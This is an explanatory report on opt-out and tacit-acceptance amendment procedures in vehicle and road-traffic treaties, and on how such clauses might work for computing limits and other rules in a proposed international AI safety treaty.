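The thresholds give each state equal weight regardless of its car production, so San Marino's objection counts as much as Japan's. The IMO, by contrast, weights states by tonnage. Under the agreement, the parties are counted as of the day of notification, while MARPOL does not specify the date.

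### What the 2017 revision changed

These rules come from a revision that a single objection would have stopped. It entered into force on 14 September 2017, according to *United Nations Agreement*, a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

The revision raised the majority needed in a vote from two thirds to four fifths, according to the European Parliament's *United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) 'Revised 1958 Agreement'*. The European Union can cast its members' votes together, but the higher threshold means it needs more support from other countries. If 39 parties vote, including 24 EU states, an amendment now needs 32 votes instead of 26, so the EU must win eight of the other 15 votes instead of two. This gives countries outside the EU more protection, which may make them more willing to join, although the EU can still block any amendment alone.

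A party may also keep issuing approvals under an older version of a Regulation, which helps manufacturers that sell in countries with less demanding rules. Other parties normally don't have to accept these approvals unless the amendment provides a transition period. A party that uses this right still cannot keep out products that meet the latest version.

The order in which the parties adopt versions of a regulation can therefore matter. Regulation No. 154 on emissions has two levels of requirements. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R154* (2022) explains that when the parties were updating it in 2022, they adopted a further set of amendments so that Level 2 would remain the latest version, which all of them had to recognise.

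Another clause lets a party ask to approve a product as an exception if it uses technology that an existing Regulation does not cover and that cannot meet the Regulation's requirements. The parties applying the Regulation can authorise this by four fifths of the votes cast.

### Regulation No. 157, from 60 to 130 km/h

Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which control a car's speed and steering on a motorway while a person stays ready to take over. The original version allowed them only at speeds up to 60 km/h. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ALKS* (2020), the formal proposal dates from 6 April 2020, and the parties adopted it on 24 June by 42 votes to none, with one abstention. The United Nations dates the notification to 22 July and the entry into force to 22 January 2021.

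Four months before the original version took effect, Germany proposed raising the speed limit to 130 km/h and allowing lane changes. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), China, Britain, France and several others supported the proposals in September 2020. Switzerland opposed the higher speed because it was already revising its traffic rules on the basis of 60 km/h. Japan, Canada and the United States did not support the proposals either.

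A smaller group then worked on following distances, wrong-way drivers and how far ahead a system must detect obstacles. The text went to a vote in June 2022. The entry-into-force dates below are from GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157*.

| Version | Proposed | Vote | In force | Months from proposal | Months from vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, up to 60 km/h | April 2020 | June 2020 | 22 January 2021 | 9½ | 7 |
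| Extension to trucks | September 2020 | November 2021 | 22 June 2022 | 21 | 7 |
| 130 km/h and lane changes | September 2020 | June 2022 | 4 January 2023 | 27 | 6½ |

The first row counts from a finished draft and leaves out earlier work on automated steering, so it understates how long the original took. The 130 km/h version took just over seven months from its finished draft of 31 May 2022. Negotiation took up most of the longer periods, and the silence procedure added about six and a half months each time. By comparison, a SOLAS amendment needs at least 18 months after the vote to enter into force.

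The UN status page lists 11 notices of amendments to the Regulation between October 2021 and January 2026. Some of the later amendments restrict what the systems may do. In June 2025 the parties voted to limit ordinary lane changes to roads where the system can assess and handle the speed of an approaching vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022) records the vote as 37 to none, after two votes of 39 to none on smaller amendments. About 20 parties that apply the Regulation missed each vote.

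The number of amendments makes their absence easier to understand. In November 2021 alone, the parties adopted 62 amendments to various Regulations, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Unless someone objected, all would take effect on the same day the following June. A small transport ministry could hardly study them all in six months.

Switzerland still applies Regulation No. 157. To keep the Regulation's 60 km/h limit after the June 2022 vote, it would have needed about 11 other parties to object too. Otherwise, it could either accept approvals of the faster systems or leave the whole Regulation. But the 1958 Agreement covers the approval and sale of vehicles and does not govern when drivers may take their hands off the wheel, so Switzerland could still restrict the use of these systems through its own traffic law.

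### The 2026 rules for fully automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the forum adopted rules for vehicles that can do all the driving themselves. It voted on the same requirements twice, once under the 1958 Agreement and once under a separate 1998 agreement. The 1958 version is Regulation No. 185. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, more than half of the agreement's 62 parties took part, and all those that did voted in favour.

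Regulation No. 157 sets a maximum speed and lists what a system must do. The new rules depend more on what manufacturers can demonstrate, and do not set a single performance figure for a vehicle to pass. The law firm Sidley's note *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes their main requirement, a safety case, as a structured argument from evidence that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market.

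UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) lists the other duties. Manufacturers need an audited system for managing safety throughout the product's life. They must also test the vehicle on tracks and real roads, and show that their simulations are credible. The vehicle must drive at least as well as a competent human. After sale, manufacturers must monitor and report their vehicles' performance, and each vehicle must store safety data. The forum also amended about 90 existing Regulations so that they work for vehicles with no steering wheel or pedals.

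The depositary notice for Regulation No. 185 (United Nations, 2026) is dated 30 July and gives the parties six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them object, which would take thirteen objections, the Regulation will take effect in late January 2027, about seven months after the vote. UN News expected the rules to enter into force in about a month, which is too early for this Regulation. Drafting took far longer than this procedure, with Sidley putting the work on the global rules at roughly ten years.

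Governments were already discussing changes to the Regulation in October 2026, before it took effect. GlobalAutoRegs lists proposals from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway on how a car should hand control back to a person. Britain pointed out requirements that had no matching test or assessment. Japan raised the harder problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which one AI model does everything from perceiving the road to choosing an action. Investigators may be unable to establish why such a system caused a crash.

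The Netherlands suggested regulating a manufacturer's process for developing and changing its AI, partly so that each model update would not need a new approval. Even a fast amendment procedure does not solve this problem, because a manufacturer may change its software many times between two versions of a Regulation.

*First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the motoring federation FIA, describes the rules as a starting point that will need refining as the technology matures. The short silence period makes the rules easier to amend, but governments still have to agree on the changes.

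### How silence changed the meaning of "driver"

An approved automated car must also comply with traffic law. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver, which a driverless vehicle would seem to breach. The convention's parties added Article 34 bis to address this. According to the UK government's explanatory memorandum (2021), the article deems the requirement met if the vehicle uses an automated driving system that complies with domestic and international technical regulations and with domestic law on how such systems may operate.

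The convention has its own silence procedure. The United Nations circulated its *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and New Article 34 bis* (2021) in January 2021, giving parties 12 months to respond. The amendment would fail if more than a third of them rejected it or asked for a conference. Tractatenblad's *Amendments to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* (2021) adds that the amendment would not apply to a party that did either. Too few parties did so to block it, and the Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis* gives 14 July 2022 as the date of entry into force, 18 months after the proposal.

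Article 34 bis changed a basic assumption of road law, so it was more than a technical update. It is also in the body of the convention, and SOLAS and MARPOL require explicit acceptance for amendments to that part of a treaty. The British government laid the text before Parliament in October 2021, about three months before the deadline for refusing it, so members at least had a chance to examine it in time.

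The procedure probably caused less trouble here than over the carbon price because the article lets countries allow driverless cars but does not require them to. A government that dislikes driverless cars can keep them off its roads under its own law, so it gives up little by not objecting.

### Why the United States and China stay outside

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the government checks them after they go on sale. The 1958 Agreement allows a party to use self-certification, but other parties need only recognise type approvals. If the United States joined and applied a Regulation, it would have to accept vehicles approved abroad, but other parties would not have to recognise American certificates.

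Self-certification does not completely prevent a country from joining the agreement, however. According to session statements in GlobalAutoRegs, Australia belongs to the agreement without issuing type approvals. The United States could also join and declare that it would apply none of the Regulations, but it has little incentive to do so because American experts already take part in drafting.

China requires government approval, so it could fit into the system more easily. The likelier obstacle is having to accept other countries' decisions about what may enter its car market, the world's largest. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that China led the drafting of the new rules' core content but is writing its own, more detailed mandatory standards.

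Both countries belong to the 1998 agreement, which produces global technical regulations. These have no effect on carmakers until a government puts them into national law. A party that votes for a regulation must submit it to its domestic rule-making process, but need not adopt the same rule. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, notes that governments can implement the new rules through either self-certification or national approval. No party has to recognise another's decisions.

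The same text has therefore led to different results. China plans stricter mandatory standards. Canada, which also voted for the global regulation, will write its own rules over the next few years, according to Vorano (2026), in *UN adopts first global rules for autonomous vehicles*. The American road safety agency is updating its voluntary guidance for manufacturers and is taking comments until July 2027.

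These differences affect a large part of the industry. The UNECE agreement, under which a state's silence counts as acceptance, does not bind China or the United States. CTV News cites an estimate that the two countries together had 8,000 robotaxis in 2025, more than twice as many as a year earlier.

### Does mutual recognition reward staying in?

Mutual recognition, unlike an exemption from a catch limit, rewards a country for taking part, since each country that applies a Regulation adds a market where the same approval is valid. Governments seem reluctant to stay out. No party had opted out of Regulation No. 171 on driver assistance when it took effect in September 2024 (United Nations, 2024), and Regulation No. 157 has 57 parties.

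The number of parties to Regulation No. 157 overstates the enthusiasm for automated lane keeping, because a Regulation applies by default. The parties include Nigeria, Uganda and Kyrgyzstan, which probably did not make a considered choice about motorway automation. A country without a car industry also gives up little by applying the Regulation. It can keep its own rules, and another government has already checked the imports it must accept.

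Carmaking countries have more at stake, but leaving would harm them less than it first appears. For example, a carmaker that sells in ten countries applying the same Regulation needs one approval. If its home country leaves and sets its own rule, the carmaker needs two approvals, one at home and one from any of the other nine countries. Nothing in the agreement's articles requires a manufacturer to be based in the country that approves its product. The carmaker may also have to build two versions of the car.

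A government that left would lose its vote on amendments to the Regulation, and its authority would no longer issue approvals under it. These losses, along with the year's notice, may deter a government from leaving over one disputed amendment. Gaining a vote and the work of issuing approvals is a weaker reason for China or the United States to join. A Chinese carmaker can seek approval from an authority in Europe and use it across the agreement's markets, while a European carmaker still has to meet China's own rules to sell there.

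Recognition also carries the risk that a manufacturer could seek approval from the authority with the fewest software specialists. This risk grows with automated driving because an authority approving a safety case judges evidence, and all the other parties have to accept its judgement. They cannot check it by repeating a measurement, as they can with a brake.

As a safeguard, the agreement lets a party ban the sale of a product that it finds in breach of a Regulation's technical requirements until the fault is corrected. If the manufacturer has not corrected it within three months, or six with an extension, the authority that approved the product must withdraw the approval. This works well for a faulty brake, but it is less clear that a government could use it because it found another authority's safety case unconvincing, if no vehicle had yet failed on the road.

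## Would opt-out amendments suit AI safety requirements?

A treaty on AI safety, like the early versions of SOLAS, would contain detailed rules for a changing technology. Tacit acceptance with an opt-out might keep those rules current. The argument for using it has five premises:

1. AI safety requirements go out of date faster than governments can ratify new ones.
2. Governments can separate these requirements from the treaty's core bargain and put them in a technical annex.
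3. Sixteen to twenty-four months from adoption to entry into force is fast enough.
4. One state's opt-out does limited harm.
5. The other parties can deny an objector something it needs, such as chips, cloud services or access to their markets.

The argument depends on all five. Governments would not need the procedure if they could ratify new AI rules in time, and letting states opt out would be dangerous if a single state outside a rule could defeat its purpose.

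Governments may soon have to choose an amendment procedure. According to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged them on 23 November 2026 to develop, within a year, a multilateral framework for AI risks with independent oversight. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he called the next day for common baselines for the most advanced systems and common ways to evaluate their risks. The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) lists agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic oversight requirements as a possible starting point. Technical annexes often contain such rules, but neither Xinhua report mentions how governments would amend them.

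### Amendment clauses in AI treaties and drafts

The Council of Europe (2024), a European human rights organisation, has an AI convention whose amendments enter into force on the thirtieth day after every party has accepted them. One government can therefore block a change by never replying. This rule is stricter than the two-thirds requirement that stalled amendments to SOLAS 1960. It matters less than it would in a more technical treaty, because the convention sets general principles and contains no computing limits or test methods. The convention also excludes national defence and most research on systems not yet available for use.

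The Council of Europe already had a slightly faster model in its modernised data protection convention. That convention has the same basic rule, but the Committee of Ministers can decide unanimously that an amendment will take effect after three years unless a party objects. A single objection still holds up the change.

The private draft *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) goes further, proposing a ban on AI systems that need more than a set amount of computing. The parties would review the limit at least once a year, and a future agency would adjust it. The draft does not specify what majority a change would need or whether a party could object. If the parties changed the limit themselves, the Vienna Convention's default rule would presumably apply, and a state that did not accept the new limit would remain bound by the old one.

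The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt work towards superintelligent AI, has produced two drafts. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It gives decisions on computing limits to a council of 15 states, which votes by majority if it cannot reach consensus within 24 hours. Ten members make a quorum, so six could change the limit for every party. Under Article XIV, a change to the main text that the council recommends counts as approved if no party rejects it within 90 days. This is a form of tacit acceptance in which one party's rejection blocks the change for everyone, and no party can exempt itself from a change that the others accept.

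The later draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), gives far fewer states a say in changes. It proposes an executive council that would at first consist of the United States and China. A technical body could change computing limits and definitions, but either country could veto the change. Both would have to agree to amend the main text. Other parties could recommend changes but would have no vote and no right to object.

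| Text | Who changes the technical rules | What an ordinary party can do |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti (2023) | A future agency | No objection procedure given |
| Council of Europe (2024) | All parties together, as the text has no separate technical rules | Block the change for everyone |
| MIRI's online draft (2025) | A majority of a 15-member council | Leave on 12 months' notice |
| Scher and colleagues (2025) | A technical body, subject to an American or Chinese veto | Leave on 12 months' notice |

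None of these texts has a clause like the one in SOLAS, with a blocking threshold and an exemption for each objector.

Other researchers have taken aviation and shipping as models, mainly for their oversight of governments. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) cites ICAO as an example of standard-setting, and both ICAO and the IMO as bodies that monitor whether governments adopt good rules. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues proposed an organisation that would certify whole jurisdictions rather than companies. Its members could restrict exports of specialised chips to uncertified jurisdictions and refuse imports that relied on AI from them. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes several proposals that combine features of ICAO, the nuclear inspectorate and other bodies. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety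 and Governance* (2026) looks at ICAO and the IMO but concludes that AI governance cannot simply copy existing institutions.

*Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) favours a framework convention with a wide scope and specific obligations where states already agree. Those obligations could then be amended through an opt-out clause. The structure resembles that of MARPOL, whose short articles govern longer annexes.

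### How fast the rules go out of date

Many proposals limit the computing used in training, the process that builds a model from data. Regulators can estimate this amount before a model exists, but a fixed limit allows more capable models as developers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year.

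The two drafts with a fixed ban show the effect. Miotti set the limit at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in November 2023, and Scher and colleagues chose the same number two years later. At the estimated rate, a model trained at that limit in late 2025 would be about as capable as one trained with nine times as much computing in late 2023. The comparison is rough because the drafts count operations at different levels of precision. Miotti wrote into the draft treaty that dangerous systems would need less computing over time.

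Ratification cannot keep pace with algorithmic progress in AI. The fastest amendments to the IMO's founding convention took about three years. If the computing needed to reach a given capability fell threefold each year, a computing limit would be 27 times too loose after that time. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

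Some AI safety requirements would last much longer. A duty to report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers or admit independent inspectors need not change when algorithms improve. Numbers, lists and test methods do go out of date. For example, Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, but they think the figure might have to fall to eight.

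Updating a treaty's computing limits may not be enough if computing stops being a good measure of danger. Scher and colleagues warn that other ways of building AI might need far less computing, so they would also restrict some research. If a treaty began with only computing limits, adding research restrictions would be a new commitment that governments could hardly treat as an update.

### When a number decides who may build what

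Under the strictest definition discussed in the carbon price dispute, a rule is technical if governments have already agreed on its purpose and on who must meet it. A lower computing limit can meet this definition. If better algorithms let developers do three times as much with the same computing, cutting the limit to a third keeps the most capable permitted model about as capable as before. If the committee cuts the limit further, it bans models that the parties had agreed to allow.

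Governments would argue about which kind of cut they were making. Suppose a limit of 10²⁴ operations has been in force for two years. If the computing needed for the same ability has halved each year, the limit should fall to 2.5 × 10²³. If it has fallen to a quarter of its previous level each year, the limit should fall to 6.25 × 10²². A company planning to use 10²³ operations could go ahead under the first limit but not the second. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can confidently predict what a new AI will be able to do before it is trained, so a committee could not settle the argument in advance by measurement. The leading developers might also know about better algorithms that they had not published.

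Monitoring limits raise the same difficulty, even though they ban nothing. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, training that uses between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, take roughly a week to perform 10²² operations. If the technical body lowered the monitoring limit to 10²¹, the same equipment could reach it in under a day, and many more laboratories would need permission from two governments, at least one of them foreign.

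A required test is easier to divide between a treaty's articles and an annex. The method for testing whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon belongs in the annex, because it will need frequent correction. The consequences of failing are part of the bargain between states, so the articles could settle whether the developer must add safeguards, keep the model off the market or stop training it. The pass mark doesn't clearly belong in either, because a committee can ban most models by setting a mark that few can reach, without changing the stated consequence.

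*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) explains why states might resist leaving such judgements to an expert council. They may weigh mass unemployment against catastrophic risks differently from the council, or be willing to take more risk. They would then see the council's power as a limit on their sovereignty and be less likely to join.

A treaty could reduce these disputes by fixing a formula at the start. For example, the limit might fall each year to a third of the previous year's level, with no new vote. Each state would know the future limits when it joined, as states knew the largest possible increase under the 1992 oil pollution protocol. Only a departure from the schedule would need an amendment. The formula would fail if progress sped up or jumped, but states would not have to argue over routine cuts.

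### What can happen in sixteen months

The table applies the same estimate of algorithmic progress to the waiting periods in existing treaties. The last column shows how many times looser a fixed computing limit would become between adoption and entry into force.

| Procedure | Months from adoption to entry into force | Limit looser by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| ICAO's standards on airline emissions | 6 | 1.7 |
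| UNECE vehicle regulations | 7 | 1.9 |
| MARPOL, shortest period | 16 | 4.3 |
| SOLAS, shortest period | 18 | 5.2 |
| Two years | 24 | 9 |
| SOLAS, usual period | 30 | 15.6 |

A committee could allow for the delay by adopting a limit 4.3 times lower than the one it wanted on the day of the vote. That would work if progress were steady, but governments would have to accept a limit that looked far too strict when they voted.

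Other parts of the industry also move faster than the IMO's procedure. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If that gap held, after 16 months Chinese models would be nine months past the current American level. Finke also reports that the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre took about four months, so a company could build and use one before the amendment took effect. Even the ship security rules adopted after 11 September 2001 took more than 18 months to come into force after governments had agreed on the text.

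An AI treaty could set shorter periods, because silence can count as acceptance after three months as well as after ten. Shipowners need time to order equipment and book a dry dock, whereas a company can comply with a lower computing limit by not starting a training run. Scher and colleagues propose giving governments 120 days to find all their large groups of AI chips and move them into declared facilities, which is a harder task.

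However, a fast procedure can leave governments too little time, because many need new legislation before they can accept an amendment. Most of the states that rejected the 2024 health amendments did so for this reason, and similar delays with an AI amendment could exempt a major developer that supported the rule.

A long notice period also gives companies a reason to start their largest projects just before the limit is lowered. The shipping emission rules for the Canadian Arctic covered ships built months before the rules took effect. An AI amendment could likewise apply, once in force, to every model trained after the day of adoption. This would make rushing less profitable, but it would not help if the developer had already published the model for anyone to copy.

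Sixteen months therefore seems acceptable for a reporting format or a routine test method. It is too long for a limit meant to stop a particular capability, unless the treaty lowers the limit automatically or allows emergency measures.

### How much harm one absentee does

Some AI rules would work like common standards, which stay useful to the states that follow them even if other states do not. Other rules would protect everyone only if every capable state complied.

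| Rule | Effect of one capable state's opt-out |
|---|---|
| Common format for incident reports | The others lose that state's reports but can still share their own |
| Common test methods | Its developers may have to repeat tests before selling abroad |
| Security of stored models | Thieves can concentrate on its companies and spread what they steal |
| Ban on training dangerous systems | It can create the danger that the ban was meant to prevent |

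Scher and colleagues take the strictest view of the last kind. They argue that nobody anywhere can be allowed to build superintelligence even once, because they think it would probably lead to human extinction. If they are right, a right to opt out defeats the purpose of the treaty.

For less absolute dangers, the harm depends on which state opts out. Suppose each of ten equally advanced states has a 1 per cent chance of causing a disaster in a given year without a rule and a 0.1 per cent chance with it. The total risk is about 10 per cent with no rule and 1 per cent if everyone complies. If one state opts out, the risk is about 1.9 per cent, so the rule still removes most of the danger. But if one leading state instead accounts for half of the original 10 per cent and opts out, the risk falls only to about 5.5 per cent.

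A state well behind the leaders can also do less immediate harm. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause would buy about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. An agreement between the United States and China without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. The other parties could use that time to persuade a state that had stayed out, but they would have no such delay if the leading state objected.

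These figures leave out how other states would react. In fisheries, an objector gains more when its competitors keep to the limit, and the same could happen in AI. A state that kept training while its rivals stopped would extend its lead, giving those rivals a reason to stop complying too. Scher and colleagues warn that other countries might follow one that left the agreement to race ahead.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* notes that there is no consensus on how serious the risks of AI are. A government mainly concerned about unreliable products could reasonably accept an opt-out, while one that feared extinction could not. The two governments might need to settle that difference before agreeing on an amendment clause.

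### What an objector could lose

In shipping, an objection has limited value because ships have to enter ports. An AI treaty would need a similar point of control. The Scher draft reserves supervised AI chips and chipmaking for parties, and a state that leaves must first surrender its large groups of AI chips or permanently disable them. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* mentions that future rules might limit access to powerful AI in places with inadequate regulation.

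This threat would be credible against most states, because they depend on foreign chips or rent computing from foreign companies. Cloud companies can end a service quickly. Chips are harder to control than ships, because a ship returns to port many times, whereas a chip keeps working for years after delivery. A government that expected to object to an amendment could stockpile chips first.

Engineers might build chips that stop working unless other governments keep renewing a licence. Scher and colleagues think reliable controls of this kind would take another two to five years to develop. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) points out that a country with its own chip industry could make chips without the agreed protections, so governments would have to keep renegotiating the limits.

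The United States is the largest AI power and the hardest to threaten. Parties that wanted to withhold chips from it would need suppliers elsewhere to join them, but American companies design many of the chips those suppliers make. The parties would still have some leverage, since Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. But Taiwan's disputed status complicates its role in any treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a separate arrangement like the one it has for nuclear inspections.

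American policy also makes a common embargo uncertain. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that President Donald Trump brought together technology executives in September, and they signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation. It also lists the head of Nvidia among those who want to develop AI at full speed.

Parties could instead restrict the objector's access to their markets by applying the amended rule to every AI product sold in their territory, wherever its developer trained it. Port states already apply MARPOL in much the same way to visiting ships from states outside the treaty. This would suit testing requirements, because the regulator can examine the product. It would do much less to enforce a limit on training, because a company could build a model for its own research or its government's use and never offer it abroad,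 just as some tankers avoid ports with strict enforcement.

The treaty would also have to authorise these penalties, because a state that objects under an opt-out clause is using a right and could complain of being punished for it. SOLAS deals with this by letting parties disregard an objector's certificates on the matter in dispute. An AI treaty could similarly let parties refuse products or chip sales covered by the disputed amendment, without cutting off all trade in AI.

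### The strongest cases for and against

Supporters can argue that governments may never achieve universal compliance, and that the likelier alternative to an opt-out is an outdated rule for everyone or no treaty. A state that objected under a SOLAS-type clause would still have to follow the other rules, perhaps including inspections and incident reports, and could withdraw its objection later. *Treaty amendment procedures* cites analysts who welcome a way around the "tyranny of consensus". Finke adds that a state's view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. Governments will want a way out, and a treaty that gives them too little freedom makes violations more likely. Refusing one amendment would do less damage than breaking the treaty or leaving it.

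The sceptics' best reply is that the most advanced states would have the most reason to object to a strict limit on advanced AI, and could do the most harm outside it. By contrast, the MARPOL parties outside Annex VI have so few ships that their absence hardly matters. Finke assumes that great powers would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. An opt-out weakens that pressure, because a state that has objected to an amendment does not violate the treaty by ignoring it.

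Sceptics also argue that opt-out amendments could bind states with few diplomats without their real agreement, a fear reported in the same study of amendment procedures. The ministry of a poorer country with no AI industry could miss the deadline for objecting to an AI rule that might prevent the country from building one.

The supporters have the better case on test methods, reporting and other common standards, which are still useful if some states opt out. The sceptics' case is stronger on limits that one leading state could defeat by opting out. An opt-out might still be worth allowing if that state would otherwise stay out of the treaty, but the other parties could not then rely on the limit for their safety.

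### One disputed limit under five designs

Suppose an AI treaty has 40 parties and bans training with more than 10²⁵ operations. After a year, its committee votes 36 to 4 to cut the limit to a third of that. State A, the largest AI power, votes against with three small allies. A has 55 per cent of the parties' computing power and its allies together have 5 per cent. A's closest rival, B, has 20 per cent and votes in favour. The other 35 states also vote in favour and share the remaining 20 per cent.

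Supporters say the cut only offsets a year's improvement in algorithms. A replies that the cut would ban projects its companies have already planned.

| Design | Does the new limit bind A? | Computing power under the new limit |
|---|---|---|
| IMO-style opt-out, counting states only | No | 40% |
| Objections weighted by computing power | No | None, because A blocks it |
| Opt-out only with reasons and review | No, if it adopts an equivalent measure | 40%, with A under its own measure |
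| Binding unless a state leaves | Yes, until it leaves | 100%, or 45% if A leaves alone |
| Temporary emergency measure | Yes, for 30 days | 100% for 30 days |

Under an IMO-style opt-out in which objections from more than a third of the parties block an amendment, opponents would need 14 objections and have four. The limit therefore takes effect for the other 36 states about 16 months later, while A's companies continue as before. B supported the cut but may not want to be bound while A is free. With a single deadline like the one in SOLAS, A could object on the last day and leave B no time to respond. Extra time like that in the whaling convention would let B respond, but if B also objected, the new limit would cover only 20 per cent of computing power.

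Objections could be weighted by computing power, so that states with half of the total can block an amendment. A has at least half, so it could block one alone. This rule would prevent a limit from binding B while leaving most of the computing power uncovered, but A's veto would also give it little reason to negotiate after the vote.

The parties would have to decide whether to count computers by location or by ownership. If a company from A runs a data centre in another state, counting by location gives the host weight for machines it may not control, much as Liberia's tonnage includes ships with Greek owners. Counting by ownership would give that weight to A. Either way, a state could gain influence by building more data centres, which the treaty might be trying to discourage. The chip registers that Scher and colleagues propose, updated at least every 90 days, could supply the figures.

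**Opt-out only with reasons and review.** Under rules like those of the South Pacific fisheries commission, A would have to show that the new limit broke the treaty or discriminated against it, and adopt an equivalent measure from the same date. For example, A might keep the old limit but require outside tests during training and stronger security. The review panel would then have to judge whether this was as safe as the lower computing limit. That would be harder than comparing tonnes of fish, as fisheries panels can do, because there is no agreed unit for measuring AI danger. A might also refuse to show the panel secret research.

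This design still gets more from A than a free opt-out would, because A is always subject to some measure. Its main weakness is that A could ignore the panel. The other parties would then need chip or market restrictions, which work worst against the largest power.

**Binding unless a state leaves.** The vote binds A, as an adjustment under the Montreal Protocol would, and A can comply or withdraw. The western Pacific tuna treaty suggests that states will accept binding votes when membership gives them access to something valuable, but A may have its own chips, researchers and market. If A left, the other parties would lose its reports and their right to inspect its laboratories, as well as its compliance with the new limit. The 36 states in favour might foresee this and not adopt the cut.

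The notice period for withdrawal would matter a great deal. Scher and colleagues want 12 months, during which the departing state would have to give up its large AI computers. This would protect the states that stay. Finke recommends four months so that a party could respond if a state outside the treaty started building a competing data centre. North Korea's withdrawal from the nuclear non-proliferation treaty suggests that a determined state may leave despite the threat of sanctions.

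**Temporary emergency measures.** Both MIRI drafts let the head of the technical body change the computing limit immediately if delay would create a security risk. The change expires after 30 days unless the council approves it. This is the only one of the five designs that could stop a dangerous project at A within days, if A obeyed. If A sat on the two-member council that Scher and colleagues propose, it could let the measure lapse after 30 days by withholding approval. On the 15-member council in the online draft, a majority could keep the measure in force over A's opposition.

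A 30-day emergency limit is also too short to cover the 16 months that an ordinary IMO-style amendment takes. It would be better suited to covering a review of A's objection. The South Pacific panel took 77 days to decide Russia's first case, so a limit that the council could renew twice, for 90 days in total, would last long enough for a similar ruling. The council would have to renew it by majority vote, because A could otherwise block a renewal and end the limit before the panel reported.
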